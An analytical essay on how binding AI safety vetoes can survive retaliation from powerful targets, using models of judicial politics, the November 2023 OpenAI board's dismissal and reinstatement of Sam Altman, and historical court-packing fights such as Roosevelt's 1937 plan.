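# Designing AI safety vetoes that can withstand backlash from powerful stakeholders

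## What a safety veto is and why it can fail when used

A safety veto is a binding power to stop or delay the training, release or use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The veto body, which holds this power, can be a court, a regulatory agency, a company's board or a single official. Similar powers exist outside AI. A constitutional court can strike down a law, an ethics board can refuse a medical trial, and an export office can withhold a licence.

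It is fairly easy to write such a power into a statute or company charter, but harder to use it against a company, government or investor strong enough to retaliate. Some vetoes turn out to be symbolic because the holder never dares to use them, the target ignores them, or someone quickly reverses them. A veto is durable if the target obeys it and the holder is still able to decide later cases. Political scientists have studied this difference mostly in courts, which also give orders to people with far more money and force than judges have.

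### How a veto differs from advice, audit and publication

An arrangement is a veto only if a developer who ignores it faces more than embarrassment. An adviser makes recommendations, which the developer of an AI system can ignore. An auditor checks the system against a standard, but a failed audit blocks release only if a rule requires a pass. Publication, for instance of a report on a model's dangerous abilities, gives outsiders information that they may or may not act on. All three can give a veto body reasons for its decisions.

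Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, similarly define a veto over research that armies might use as formal authority to halt its later use or distribution when a credible risk of weaponization appears. This veto does not restrict inquiry or publication, so it is narrower than a safety veto, which can apply to model training.

Sahoo and colleagues cite both research review boards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as precedents for veto power, but on the definition used here, the IAEA looks more like an auditor. At US institutions with federal research money, researchers cannot lawfully begin a study on human subjects until a review board approves it. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, can refuse to declare a state in compliance, but it cannot impose sanctions. It refers violations to the UN Security Council, which can. Sahoo and colleagues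 call the consequences of a nuclear violation automatic, but this is hard to reconcile with their concession that states able to block Security Council decisions can shield themselves and their allies.

### How vetoes end, and how opponents hit back

After a veto body says no, the target may obey. The veto may also survive in a narrower form, with an exception, a shorter delay, or a condition in place of a ban. A higher authority may reverse the veto, or the veto body may reverse it under pressure, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023 when it took back the chief executive it had dismissed days earlier. The opponent may also get rid of the veto body. Boris Yeltsin came close to doing this in Russia in 1993. He was angry that the constitutional court could check his power, so he suspended it, and the judges could not resume work for nearly two years (Epstein and Knight, *Efficacious judging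 on apex courts*, 2018).

An agency can lose its power to veto even when its vetoes are obeyed. For example, a government can follow the agency's order in March and cut the agency's budget in September. The order stays in effect, but the agency probably never issues another.

Narrowing can also happen without announcement. *Pushing boundaries*, a study of how German lawmakers deal with their constitutional court, lists some methods: lawmakers pass a policy with the same substance as the one the court struck down, reach the same end through informal arrangements, or delay compliance indefinitely. An AI developer under a veto could try the same things, for example by offering a blocked model under another name.

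Retaliation is action against a veto body because of what it decided. It takes these main forms:

- Dismissal: the opponent fires or impeaches the people who decided, or refuses to reappoint them.
- Packing: the opponent adds members until the majority changes.
- Budget cuts: whoever controls the money leaves the body without the staff to do its work.
- Jurisdiction stripping: lawmakers take a class of cases or decisions out of the body's hands.
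- Non-compliance: the target carries on and dares the veto body to stop it.
- Personal sanctions: a government goes after individual members, for instance by freezing their assets or barring them from travel.
- Departure of staff or business: employees, customers or investors leave, or threaten to, until the body gives way.

Epstein and Knight list most of these as weapons that governments use against courts, along with some subtler ones, such as requiring a supermajority of judges to strike down a law. They do not list personal sanctions or walkouts. Walkouts deserve attention in the AI industry because employees with other job offers can stage them without holding public office.

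The forms also differ in how precisely an opponent can aim them. Political scientist Keith Whittington stresses in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review* (2003) that the US Congress cannot sanction the Supreme Court precisely. If Congress packs the Court or strips its jurisdiction in response to one hated ruling, it also damages the Court for every later case, including those in which legislators would have liked the result. Legislators must therefore judge the Court's decisions as a whole, which protects judges a good deal. A board member has no such protection if an owner can replace them and leave the rest of the board in place.

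### When an attack pays

The standard model assumes a calculating opponent, who attacks when the chance of success times the gain exceeds what they must give up to attack.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company would gain 100 from breaking a veto body. The campaign would use up 40 in money, time and goodwill, and has a 0.6 chance of working. The expected gain is 60, so the attack is worthwhile. Now suppose a new rule allows dismissal of the body's members only for proven misconduct, and this halves the chance of success to 0.3. The expected gain falls to 30, which is less than 40, so the company leaves the body alone. Making an attack use up more resources can also deter the company. If the chance of success stays at 0.6 but an attack would use up 70, perhaps because the company would have to conduct it in public and would lose customers, the expected gain of 60 is too small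 to justify it.

Whittington works with a fuller account of the gain. Let *D* be the harm that legislators suffer from rulings they dislike, counting both how many there are and how much each matters. Let *U* be the usefulness to them of having an independent court, and *C* the political cost of attacking it. They attack only if

*D* > *U* + *C*.

This inequality leaves out the chance that the attack fails. If the attack succeeds with probability *p*, and assuming the legislators lose the court's usefulness only if it succeeds, the condition becomes *p*(*D* − *U*) > *C*. The gain in the simple model is therefore *D* − *U*, the relief from unwelcome decisions minus the usefulness the attacker would lose. In the illustration, an opponent who would lose 50 of usefulness along with the veto body gains only 50 from breaking it. At a 0.6 chance of success, the expected gain is 30, so an attack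 costing 40 is no longer worthwhile, even though the rules and the cost of attacking haven't changed.

Whittington offers several reasons why people with power might find an independent court useful. Judges see how laws work in practice and can weed out the failures. A court that restrains today's majority will also restrain its rivals after the next election. Legislators can leave unpopular decisions to judges and escape the blame, and they can rely on the court to keep other officials, such as those in state governments, in line. Some of these reasons also apply to AI. A developer may tolerate a veto body that also holds back its competitors, or one that takes the blame for a delay the developer privately wanted.

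The cost side is shakier. An attack on a court uses up time that legislators could spend on other laws, and it can split their own coalition. The public may also punish them for it, but Whittington is doubtful: if people back a court only when they like its rulings, this part of the cost shrinks towards zero. (Researchers have since tested whether the public protects courts.)

An opponent can also lower *D* without reducing the veto body's independence. Some repressive governments have moved the most sensitive cases to special courts under their control and left the ordinary courts free to decide the rest. The ordinary judges then face less pressure because they no longer hear the cases that would cause conflict. If the same happened to a safety veto, the body would lose the cases about the most capable and profitable models, and it could stay independent for years without deciding anything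 important.

### How a veto body retreats in advance

Judges can make this calculation too. Vanberg notes in *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency* (2004) that most courts have few means to force anyone to comply, and that governing majorities may be tempted to evade rulings they dislike. A court that foresees defiance or an attack may therefore make a strategic retreat by softening its decision or avoiding one.

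*Pushing boundaries* contains a simple formal version. Suppose the judges believe that a law is unconstitutional. Leaving it in place costs them *a*. If they strike it down and lawmakers obey, they lose nothing. If they strike it down and lawmakers defy them, the bad law stays, which costs *a*, and the court suffers damage *k* to its standing on top. With *q* as the probability of defiance, striking the law down has an expected cost of *q*(*a* + *k*), so the judges should do it only while

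*q* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *k*).

If *a* and *k* are both 50 (again, invented numbers), the court retreats once defiance becomes more likely than not. If *k* rises to 150, it retreats once the probability of defiance passes one quarter. So a court that fears defiance enough will give way to lawmakers who would probably have obeyed it. Past that threshold, the court is in what the literature calls the non-compliance trap. It expects defiance and upholds everything, and because the lawmakers know this, it no longer checks them.

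Courts can retreat without openly giving in. Epstein and Knight, who on the whole recommend some retreat to judges, describe courts that read the law in line with the current government's wishes or develop doctrines for avoiding dangerous cases. Courts can also be vague. In *The Value of Vagueness*, Staton and Vanberg (2008) ask why judges write vague rulings when officials are less likely to carry them out than clear ones. Part of the answer is that open defiance of a clear order exposes a court's weakness, whereas nobody can be quite sure that an official has defied a vague one. The US Supreme Court's 1955 follow-up to *Brown v. Board of Education*, its ruling against school segregation, left open exactly what compliance required. A veto body could do something similar by allowing a release "with adequate safeguards" without saying what would count as adequate.

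The threat of an attack can be enough to make a court back down. For *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* (2009), Tom Clark interviewed three Supreme Court justices and ten former law clerks, and concluded that the justices treat hostile bills in Congress as evidence of the Court's public standing. "The Court is pretty good about knowing how far it can go," one justice said. In Clark's model, Congress knows whether the public would back the Court in a confrontation, but the Court does not. Congress may bluff, because it prefers a deferential Court whatever the public thinks. The justices know this, but they still back down if they already think they have probably lost public support.

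Clark then collected every bill to curb the federal courts' power between 1877 and 2006. In that period the Court struck down 284 federal laws. His statistical model predicts that it would have struck down another 143 if Congress had introduced no such bills. That estimate deserves some caution because it describes a situation that never occurred. The bills had their clearest effect when the same party dominated Congress and the Court, and no clear effect when the two were opposed. This supports Clark's explanation over a simple fear that the bills might pass. Threats from political enemies are more likely to be serious, so that fear should have had more effect when the two were opposed, whereas Clark's explanation fits the pattern because a warning is more believable when it comes from friends.

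### Why the absence of conflict proves little

In the earlier illustration, when the chance of a successful attack is 0.3, the company leaves the veto body alone because an attack would not be worthwhile. When the chance is 0.6, an attack would be worthwhile, and the veto body, knowing this, may approve whatever the company asks. An observer would see no open fights in either case, so their absence can mean that the powerful respect the veto body or that the veto body fears them. Whittington notes a third possibility, that the two agree. From the outside, an independent court that agrees with those in power looks the same as a powerless one.

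Telling these apart requires cases in which the veto body had a strong reason to say no. *Pushing boundaries* looks for them among German federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015 that the constitutional court later reviewed. Lawmakers had passed some of these laws despite credible expert advice that they were unconstitutional. In December 2008, for example, they allowed federal police to monitor suspects' online activity covertly, months after the court had struck down a state law with virtually the same provisions. The study finds that the court was more lenient when lawmakers had ignored such advice, although judges who looked only at the law should have been stricter. This is apparently because lawmakers who ignore a warning may well ignore a ruling too. Such leniency is a problem for anyone designing a veto because it rewards the targets most willing to defy it.

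Courts are attacked even though judges who foresaw an attack could retreat in time to avoid it. Epstein and Knight give two explanations. Judges are wrong about what their opponents want or will do, or they sometimes decide that the punishment is bearable and rule as they think right. The famous clashes are therefore an unrepresentative sample, because they leave out vetoes that judges didn't dare to issue and attacks that opponents didn't think worth mounting.

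### Ethics review without a power to refuse

Sahoo and colleagues argue that relying on advice and disclosure instead of a veto changes little. Responsibility for a piece of AI research is spread across researchers, universities, funders and buyers, so nobody has both the authority and the duty to stop a harmful use. An institution that holds back on its own loses the contract to a rival. A documented review can also make people feel that they have done their duty by deliberating, and they then do what they had already planned.

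These mechanisms are plausible, and the last is familiar from committee work. The paper also turns them into a small mathematical model, which is weaker evidence than it looks. In the model, responsibility passes along a chain of *n* actors, and the share that anyone can enforce is α^(*n*−1)/*n*, where α is the chance that each further actor coordinates. With the paper's default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this share is about 0.13. Under competition, voluntary restraint settles at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model then multiplies the amount of ethics review by enforceability and by restraint to get the share of harm prevented. Even with the maximum amount of review, that share is about 2 percent.

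For the case with a veto, the model sets enforceability to 1 and restraint to the level the veto requires. If that level is 0.9, the veto prevents 90 percent of the harm. The contrast with the no-veto case is large, but it follows directly from the assumption that everyone obeys. If enforceability is 0.3 and nothing else changes, the same veto prevents 27 percent of the harm.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a veto remains theoretical if the people who use it face retaliation, and they propose tenure, whistleblower protection, indemnity against lawsuits and legal bans on reprisals. Their model includes neither the retaliation nor these protections, and no actor in it can fire the committee, cut its funding or ignore its decision. Their argument gives a good reason to want a veto, but only actual confrontations can show how far enforceability falls below 1 once a powerful target fights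 back.

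## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal gave up their seats. The directors had a very strong legal position, since a nonprofit controlled the company, they owed no duty to investors, and no shareholder could vote them out.

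The directors said they dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with them, and they did not rule on the safety of any product. The dismissal was therefore not a safety veto, but it tested the authority the board would have needed to enforce one. A board that cannot remove a chief executive it distrusts is unlikely to be able to make that person hold back a profitable model.

### Who controlled OpenAI

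OpenAI's founders were discussing a safety veto before the company existed. In October 2015 Altman suggested to Elon Musk, who would provide much of the early money, that a small safety board should hold the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The emails became public in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit mission. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarizes them.

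OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm beneath it to raise capital. In a 2018 term sheet, also among the trial exhibits, OpenAI warned investors that the directors' duties ran "exclusively to the Nonprofit" and that investors would be wise to treat their money as a donation. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board that year, testified that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported.

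By 2023 the investors and staff had far more at stake than donors do. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to the for-profit arm, and it supplied the computing power on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. Many employees held equity. A group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so the crisis threatened a payout that many of them expected soon. (OpenAI restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit now holds a minority stake in a public benefit corporation.)

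The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Several other directors had recently left. Their departures mattered to Sutskever, who had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of sworn testimony from October 2025, he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

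### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Thursday 16 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) uses text messages and testimony to reconstruct much of what followed.

The board announced its decision on Friday. In OpenAI's (2023) statement, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered their work, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee and report to Murati. Brockman quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports of three more departures, including research director Jakub Pachocki's.

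Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of the dismissal. He later testified that the board should have contacted its "largest investor and strategic partner" first, and he called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return with the executives and looked for a replacement. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup". At one meeting the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

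On Sunday the board issued a statement standing by its decision, again without details. Murati, whom it had appointed two days earlier, was already trying to rehire Altman, and she told Nadella that she would not sign the statement. The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. At about 2:30 on Monday morning Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

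By then Nadella had offered to hire Altman and Brockman, along with every OpenAI employee who wanted to work under Altman at Microsoft. OpenAI staff wrote to the board threatening to accept this offer unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Within days, more than 750 of the roughly 770 employees had signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. On Monday morning, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign".

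The board agreed to rehire Altman on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not return to the board until March 2024. Jurors at the 2026 trial saw texts in which Altman, after his dismissal, discussed possible new directors with Nadella, the head of the company's largest investor, to which the directors owed no duty.

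### Conflicting accounts of the reasons

Toner testified that no single act led to the dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). One example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner learned about from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

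Some of the complaints concerned safety reviews by a joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee that approved releases. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that this committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors therefore could not be sure that anyone obeyed the small veto body OpenAI already had.

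In another example, Murati testified in her deposition that Altman told her the legal department saw no need for the safety board to review a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No" (*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's. But she described her concerns about Altman as "completely management related".

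Sutskever included the same episode in a 52-page memo for the three independent directors. The memo opened with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions about his conduct "disappear".

Sutskever's answers under questioning made the memo look less solid. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon or to several other people whose experiences he described, and said that doing so "didn't occur" to him. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but no facts that changed his view. Altman denied being dishonest at the trial and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy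 businessperson."

Toner and Murati disagree about who let the board down. Murati testified that the directors had not followed a trustworthy or transparent process and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner replied in effect that Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman and then would not tell her own team that she had. Murati had wanted the board to legitimize its decision before she served as interim chief executive. Toner said that Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind", meaning that Murati's own support would have legitimized the decision.

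The directors also give different accounts of their brief contact with Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever testified that during the weekend the two companies discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, that Toner seemed the most supportive director, and that practical obstacles soon ended the talks. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly disputed this. She denied arranging the call and said the other directors had not supported a merger.

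The trial did not settle any of this. The advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The texts and memos from the time are better evidence than the testimony given years later in a bitter lawsuit. However, they mostly show what people believed about Altman, and much of that was second-hand.

### The WilmerHale review

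In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

The summary supports the old board on some points. WilmerHale concluded that the statement of 17 November accurately described the board's decision and reasons, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". But it criticized them for acting on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether the board had good grounds to dismiss him.

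WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. The testimony about safety reviews doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the directors complained that Altman had misled people about the reviews and had not judged any particular model dangerous. But directors who can't trust what they are told about safety checks have a kind of safety problem, and the summary makes honesty and safety look like more separate issues than they were.

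A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2023). Both got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back, which gave them some reason to want the matter closed. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Shivon Zilis, a former director who is close to Musk, complained at the trial that the public never learned what had really happened. Her ties to Musk are a reason to treat her complaint with caution, but only publishing the full report could resolve it.

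### Why legal authority was not enough

Nobody overruled the directors. After they removed Altman and Brockman from the board, four remained, and when Sutskever changed sides the other three still had a majority. They could lawfully have refused to resign, but they would soon have been governing a company with almost no staff. Stronger protection against removal would have made no difference, because nobody tried to remove them by legal means.

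The staff could leave because Microsoft had the money to pay them and the computers they needed. The board legally controlled OpenAI, but it could not make the staff stay, and another company owned the computers. Nadella testified that if OpenAI imploded, Microsoft's position would not simply disappear: "We have agency." He also had reason to act fast, because Altman and Brockman might otherwise have started a new company or gone to Google or Musk.

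This offer made signing the letter much less risky for employees. If the board backed down, their jobs and the share sale would probably survive, and if it did not, they could work at Microsoft. Each new signature also made the collapse of OpenAI more likely, which gave the remaining employees another reason to sign. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed only because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The more than 750 signatures therefore do not show that everyone who signed thought Altman had been honest.

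During the 2017 negotiations over OpenAI's future, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to build artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence). Six years later, both acted on Musk's view instead, Brockman by quitting and Sutskever by joining the threat to quit.

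The board's silence about its reasons made things worse. Some courts shield themselves by issuing vague orders, but the OpenAI directors gave a clear order to remove Altman and were vague about why. Reversing the order was therefore an obvious defeat, and sympathetic employees had nothing to defend. The directors had the memo and explained their reasons to Murati in private, but publishing those reasons would have exposed her, their interim chief executive, as a source.

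For a related reason, the directors had no prepared allies. They feared that Altman would stop them if he found out, so they told almost nobody. Secrecy allowed them to complete the vote on Thursday, but it meant they had no support ready on Friday. Telling Nadella in advance might have won the board a few days' patience, or it might have given Altman's most powerful supporter time to prevent the dismissal. A veto body can avoid this dilemma only if it can consult people its target does not control, or if it can hold out long enough after a surprise decision to explain itself.

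The board lost that time because it had no successor. It had announced that it expected a "seamless transition" under Murati, but she turned against the decision almost at once, and the staff did not know Shear. Sutskever worked with the employees every day, but he did not foresee the revolt either. He testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

In their law journal article on the episode, Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI startups to have board committees on security and safety. Such a committee might have given the directors better information about the safety reviews, and perhaps a firmer case against Altman, but it would not have kept the staff from leaving.

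### Was the board too weak, or was its decision poor?

One interpretation is that financial pressure overrode the board's decision. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, put it this way in Fortune in May 2026: "The board’s charter said one thing. The capital said another. The capital won." An interpretation less flattering to the board is that it made a poor decision and the people who had to live with it rightly forced it to reconsider. If so, we can learn little from the episode about how to make vetoes durable, since a careless veto should not last.

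A good deal of evidence supports this second reading. WilmerHale criticized the haste and the lack of a hearing. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The employees who signed the letter objected to how the directors had dismissed Altman, and Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons.

But that explanation seems incomplete, because Murati and Sutskever, who knew most about the charges and had supplied the evidence, both signed the letter. Neither signed out of a new belief that Altman was innocent. Murati stood by her criticisms at the trial and said that the problems continued after Altman's return. Sutskever said he had backed reinstatement to keep the company from being destroyed. Money may also have influenced him, although he denied being worried about his equity that weekend. (At the trial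 he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.) Most other employees did not know the detailed charges, so they could object to the process but could hardly judge whether the dismissal was justified.

The most likely explanation combines the two. The poor process left the board with few defenders, and the threatened walkout made it give in. This one case cannot show whether a careful decision would have survived the same threat.

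The order in which people signed the letter would help explain why they signed. If several hundred had signed before they knew of Microsoft's offer, that would point to anger at the board, while a jump in signatures right after the offer would suggest that it was a large part of the reason. It would also help to know whether employees with valuable shares signed sooner than recent hires with little to sell. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could say whether they gave in because they had come to doubt their case against Altman or because they expected most of OpenAI's staff to leave.

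Comparing OpenAI with other institutions could test more directly whether poor procedure or the ability to leave better explains what happened. If a body investigates properly, hears the other side, publishes full reasons and still loses its power, poor procedure cannot explain the loss. If a hasty decision stands against a target who has nowhere else to go, the ability to leave probably mattered more at OpenAI than the quality of the decision.

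## Two courts threatened with packing: the United States in 1937 and Hungary from 2010

Governments attack courts even though courts normally hear both sides and publish their reasons, which OpenAI's directors neglected to do. The US Supreme Court faced a hostile government before it had even established that it could veto laws.

### The Supreme Court avoids a confrontation in 1803

In the elections of 1800, Thomas Jefferson's party took the presidency and Congress from the Federalists. In their last weeks in power, the Federalists created 16 federal judgeships and gave them to their supporters. Jefferson's allies abolished these posts in 1802, although the Constitution lets federal judges serve for life unless Congress impeaches and convicts them. They also changed the Supreme Court's calendar so that more than a year passed before the justices could meet again.

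The justices decided *Marbury v. Madison* when they met again in February 1803. The outgoing president had appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace, but the new secretary of state, James Madison, refused to hand over the document Marbury needed to take up the post. Chief Justice John Marshall, a Federalist, wrote that Marbury was entitled to it. Madison would probably have ignored an order to deliver it, and Marshall did not give one. Marbury had relied on a law that let him bring his case straight to the Supreme Court, and Marshall held that the Constitution did not allow Congress to give the Court such cases. This was the first time the Court struck down an act of Congress, and because the government had won the case, it had no order to disobey.

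Six days later, in *Stuart v. Laird*, the Court let the abolition of the judgeships stand. In a brief opinion, Justice William Paterson wrote that Congress could move cases from one lower court to another. He did not discuss whether Congress could remove life-tenured judges by abolishing their courts, the question that divided the two parties.

The two rulings are a famous example of strategic retreat. Marshall never admitted to retreating, but many scholars find his reading of the law in *Marbury* strained, which suggests he was looking for a way out of the dispute. The Court gained a formal power and gave up the dispute that mattered to its opponents. It did not strike down another major federal law until 1857, so for half a century nobody knew whether a president would obey such a ruling.

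The retreat did not end the attacks. In 1804 the House of Representatives impeached Justice Samuel Chase, an outspoken Federalist. President Jefferson's party held 25 of the 34 Senate seats and needed 23 votes to remove Chase. No charge got more than 19, because several of its own senators voted to acquit.

### Roosevelt's plan for up to six more justices

By the 1930s the Court was using its veto often. In 1935 it struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which industries drew up codes for wages and prices. In January 1936 it ended the main farm-subsidy programme. Both were central to the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. In June 1936 the Court struck down New York's minimum wage for women by five votes to four. That November, Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states, and the Democrats took more than three-quarters of the seats in both houses of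 Congress.

On 5 February 1937 Roosevelt announced a bill to enlarge the Supreme Court. The Constitution does not fix the number of justices, and Congress had already changed that number several times by ordinary law. Under the bill, the president could appoint up to six additional justices, one for each justice who had served at least ten years and did not retire within six months of turning 70. Six of the nine justices were already over 70.

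To control a court with *f* friendly members and *h* hostile ones, a government needs to add *n* loyal members such that *f* + *n* > *h*. Roosevelt's administration had lost the farm case by six votes to three. With six more loyal justices, it would have won nine to six. It would have needed only two added justices to reverse the New York ruling.

Roosevelt at first said the bill would help elderly judges who could not keep up with their work. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered in a letter to the Senate that the Court was up to date and that more justices would slow it down. Workload has remained a popular justification for adding seats. *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes how Republican legislatures in Arizona and Georgia each added two seats to their state's supreme court in 2016. Sponsors in both states cited growing caseloads, while Democrats called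 the expansions packing. Arizona's bill passed despite the chief justice's objection. A similar bill had failed there in 2011, when a previous chief justice also objected.

While Roosevelt's bill was still before the Senate, the Supreme Court began to uphold the kinds of law it had been striking down. On 29 March, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it upheld Washington state's minimum wage for women by five votes to four. On 12 April it upheld the National Labor Relations Act, which protects trade unions, by the same margin. In May it upheld Social Security, the new system of pensions and unemployment insurance. Justice Owen Roberts, who had voted to strike down New York's minimum wage, was in the majority each time.

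On 18 May Justice Willis Van Devanter, one of four justices who reliably opposed the New Deal, announced that he would retire. The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected Roosevelt's bill the same day by ten votes to eight, and seven of the ten senators who voted against it were Democrats. A weaker version followed, but in July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which ended the proposal to add justices.

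### Did the threat change the rulings?

When the justices discussed the Washington case in December 1936, Roberts voted to uphold the law. This was about seven weeks before Roosevelt announced the packing plan, which he had kept secret from almost everyone, including most of his own party's leaders in Congress. Roberts's first vote therefore could not have been a response to the plan, although Versteeg describes his change of side, soon known as the "switch in time that saved nine", as one. The ruling came out only in March because Justice Harlan Stone was ill, which left the Court divided four to four, and the other justices waited for him.

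In a 1945 memorandum for Justice Felix Frankfurter, Roberts explained why he had voted differently in June. He wrote that New York's lawyers had not asked the Court to overrule its 1923 decision against minimum wages. They had argued only that their law was different from the one struck down in 1923, and he did not believe it was. This is a possible legal reason, but he gave it years later, when he had a reputation to defend.

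Roberts could still have been under political pressure when he voted in December, even if he knew nothing of this particular plan. The vote came six weeks after Roosevelt's landslide, and members of Congress had been proposing limits on the Court's power since before the election, so he may have worried about what an angry Congress might do.

The labour relations case fits the packing explanation better. The justices heard it within a week of Roosevelt's announcement. Less than a year earlier, Roberts had joined a ruling that Congress could not regulate labour relations in coal mining, but he now accepted that it could regulate them at a steel company.

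The legal historian Barry Cushman disputes this explanation too. The Court's doctrine had been shifting since at least 1934, when Roberts wrote a decision upholding state control of milk prices. Congress had also drafted some of the later laws more carefully, and by the spring of 1937 the packing bill was visibly in trouble, which should have made the justices less afraid of it. These are good reasons to doubt that the plan alone changed the Court, but the election may still have mattered. Roberts destroyed his papers, so we may never know what he was thinking in April.

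Whatever the cause, the Court kept its nine seats but lost most of its veto over economic regulation. It rarely struck down such regulation on the same grounds again, and by 1943 Roosevelt had filled eight seats through ordinary retirements and deaths. Measuring the Court's durability only by whether Congress had enlarged it would miss these changes.

### Court-curbing bills from 1877 to 2006

One episode with one uncertain vote cannot show whether threats generally make judges more cautious, so it is worth examining more closely how Clark estimated that hostile bills in Congress had kept the Court from striking down 143 federal laws.

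Clark counted every "legislative proposal to restrict, remove, or otherwise limit judicial power". He searched the indexes of the House and Senate journals for the years up to 1937, then a digest of all bills, and from 1989 an online database. To check that changing sources did not distort the count, he ran all three searches for 1981 to 1989, and the results matched completely. Most of the bills attacked the Court's powers in general. A congressman told Clark that a "scalpel" might be easier to enact but that a "sledgehammer" gets more attention. Many of the bills never got a committee hearing.

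He then compared the number of bills in one year with the number of federal laws the Court struck down in the next. His statistical model compares years in which the same justices sat, so a change of judges cannot explain the result. It also gives much more weight to a rise from no bills to about ten than to a rise from ten to 20. According to the model, the Court strikes down roughly half as many laws after a year with 25 hostile bills as after a year with none. Since the Court strikes down only about two federal laws a year, that means between ten and 20 fewer per decade.

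The general result is fairly robust. It holds when Clark uses finer measures of the justices' ideology, and when he uses the proportion of laws struck down instead of the number. The weakest results come from the models that use direct polling on confidence in the Court, which cover only 32 years. With a different time-series method, the effect in those years is no longer distinguishable from zero.

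A larger problem is that the evidence doesn't clearly support Clark's explanation, which is that justices read the bills as a warning about public support and believe it more readily when it comes from a friendly Congress. The results described earlier seem to fit this, but the estimate that directly compares friendly and opposing Congresses has the opposite sign from the one his theory predicts, and its margin of error is too wide to support any conclusion. The data therefore show that hostile bills coincide with fewer vetoes, but not whether the justices fear the bills or the public.

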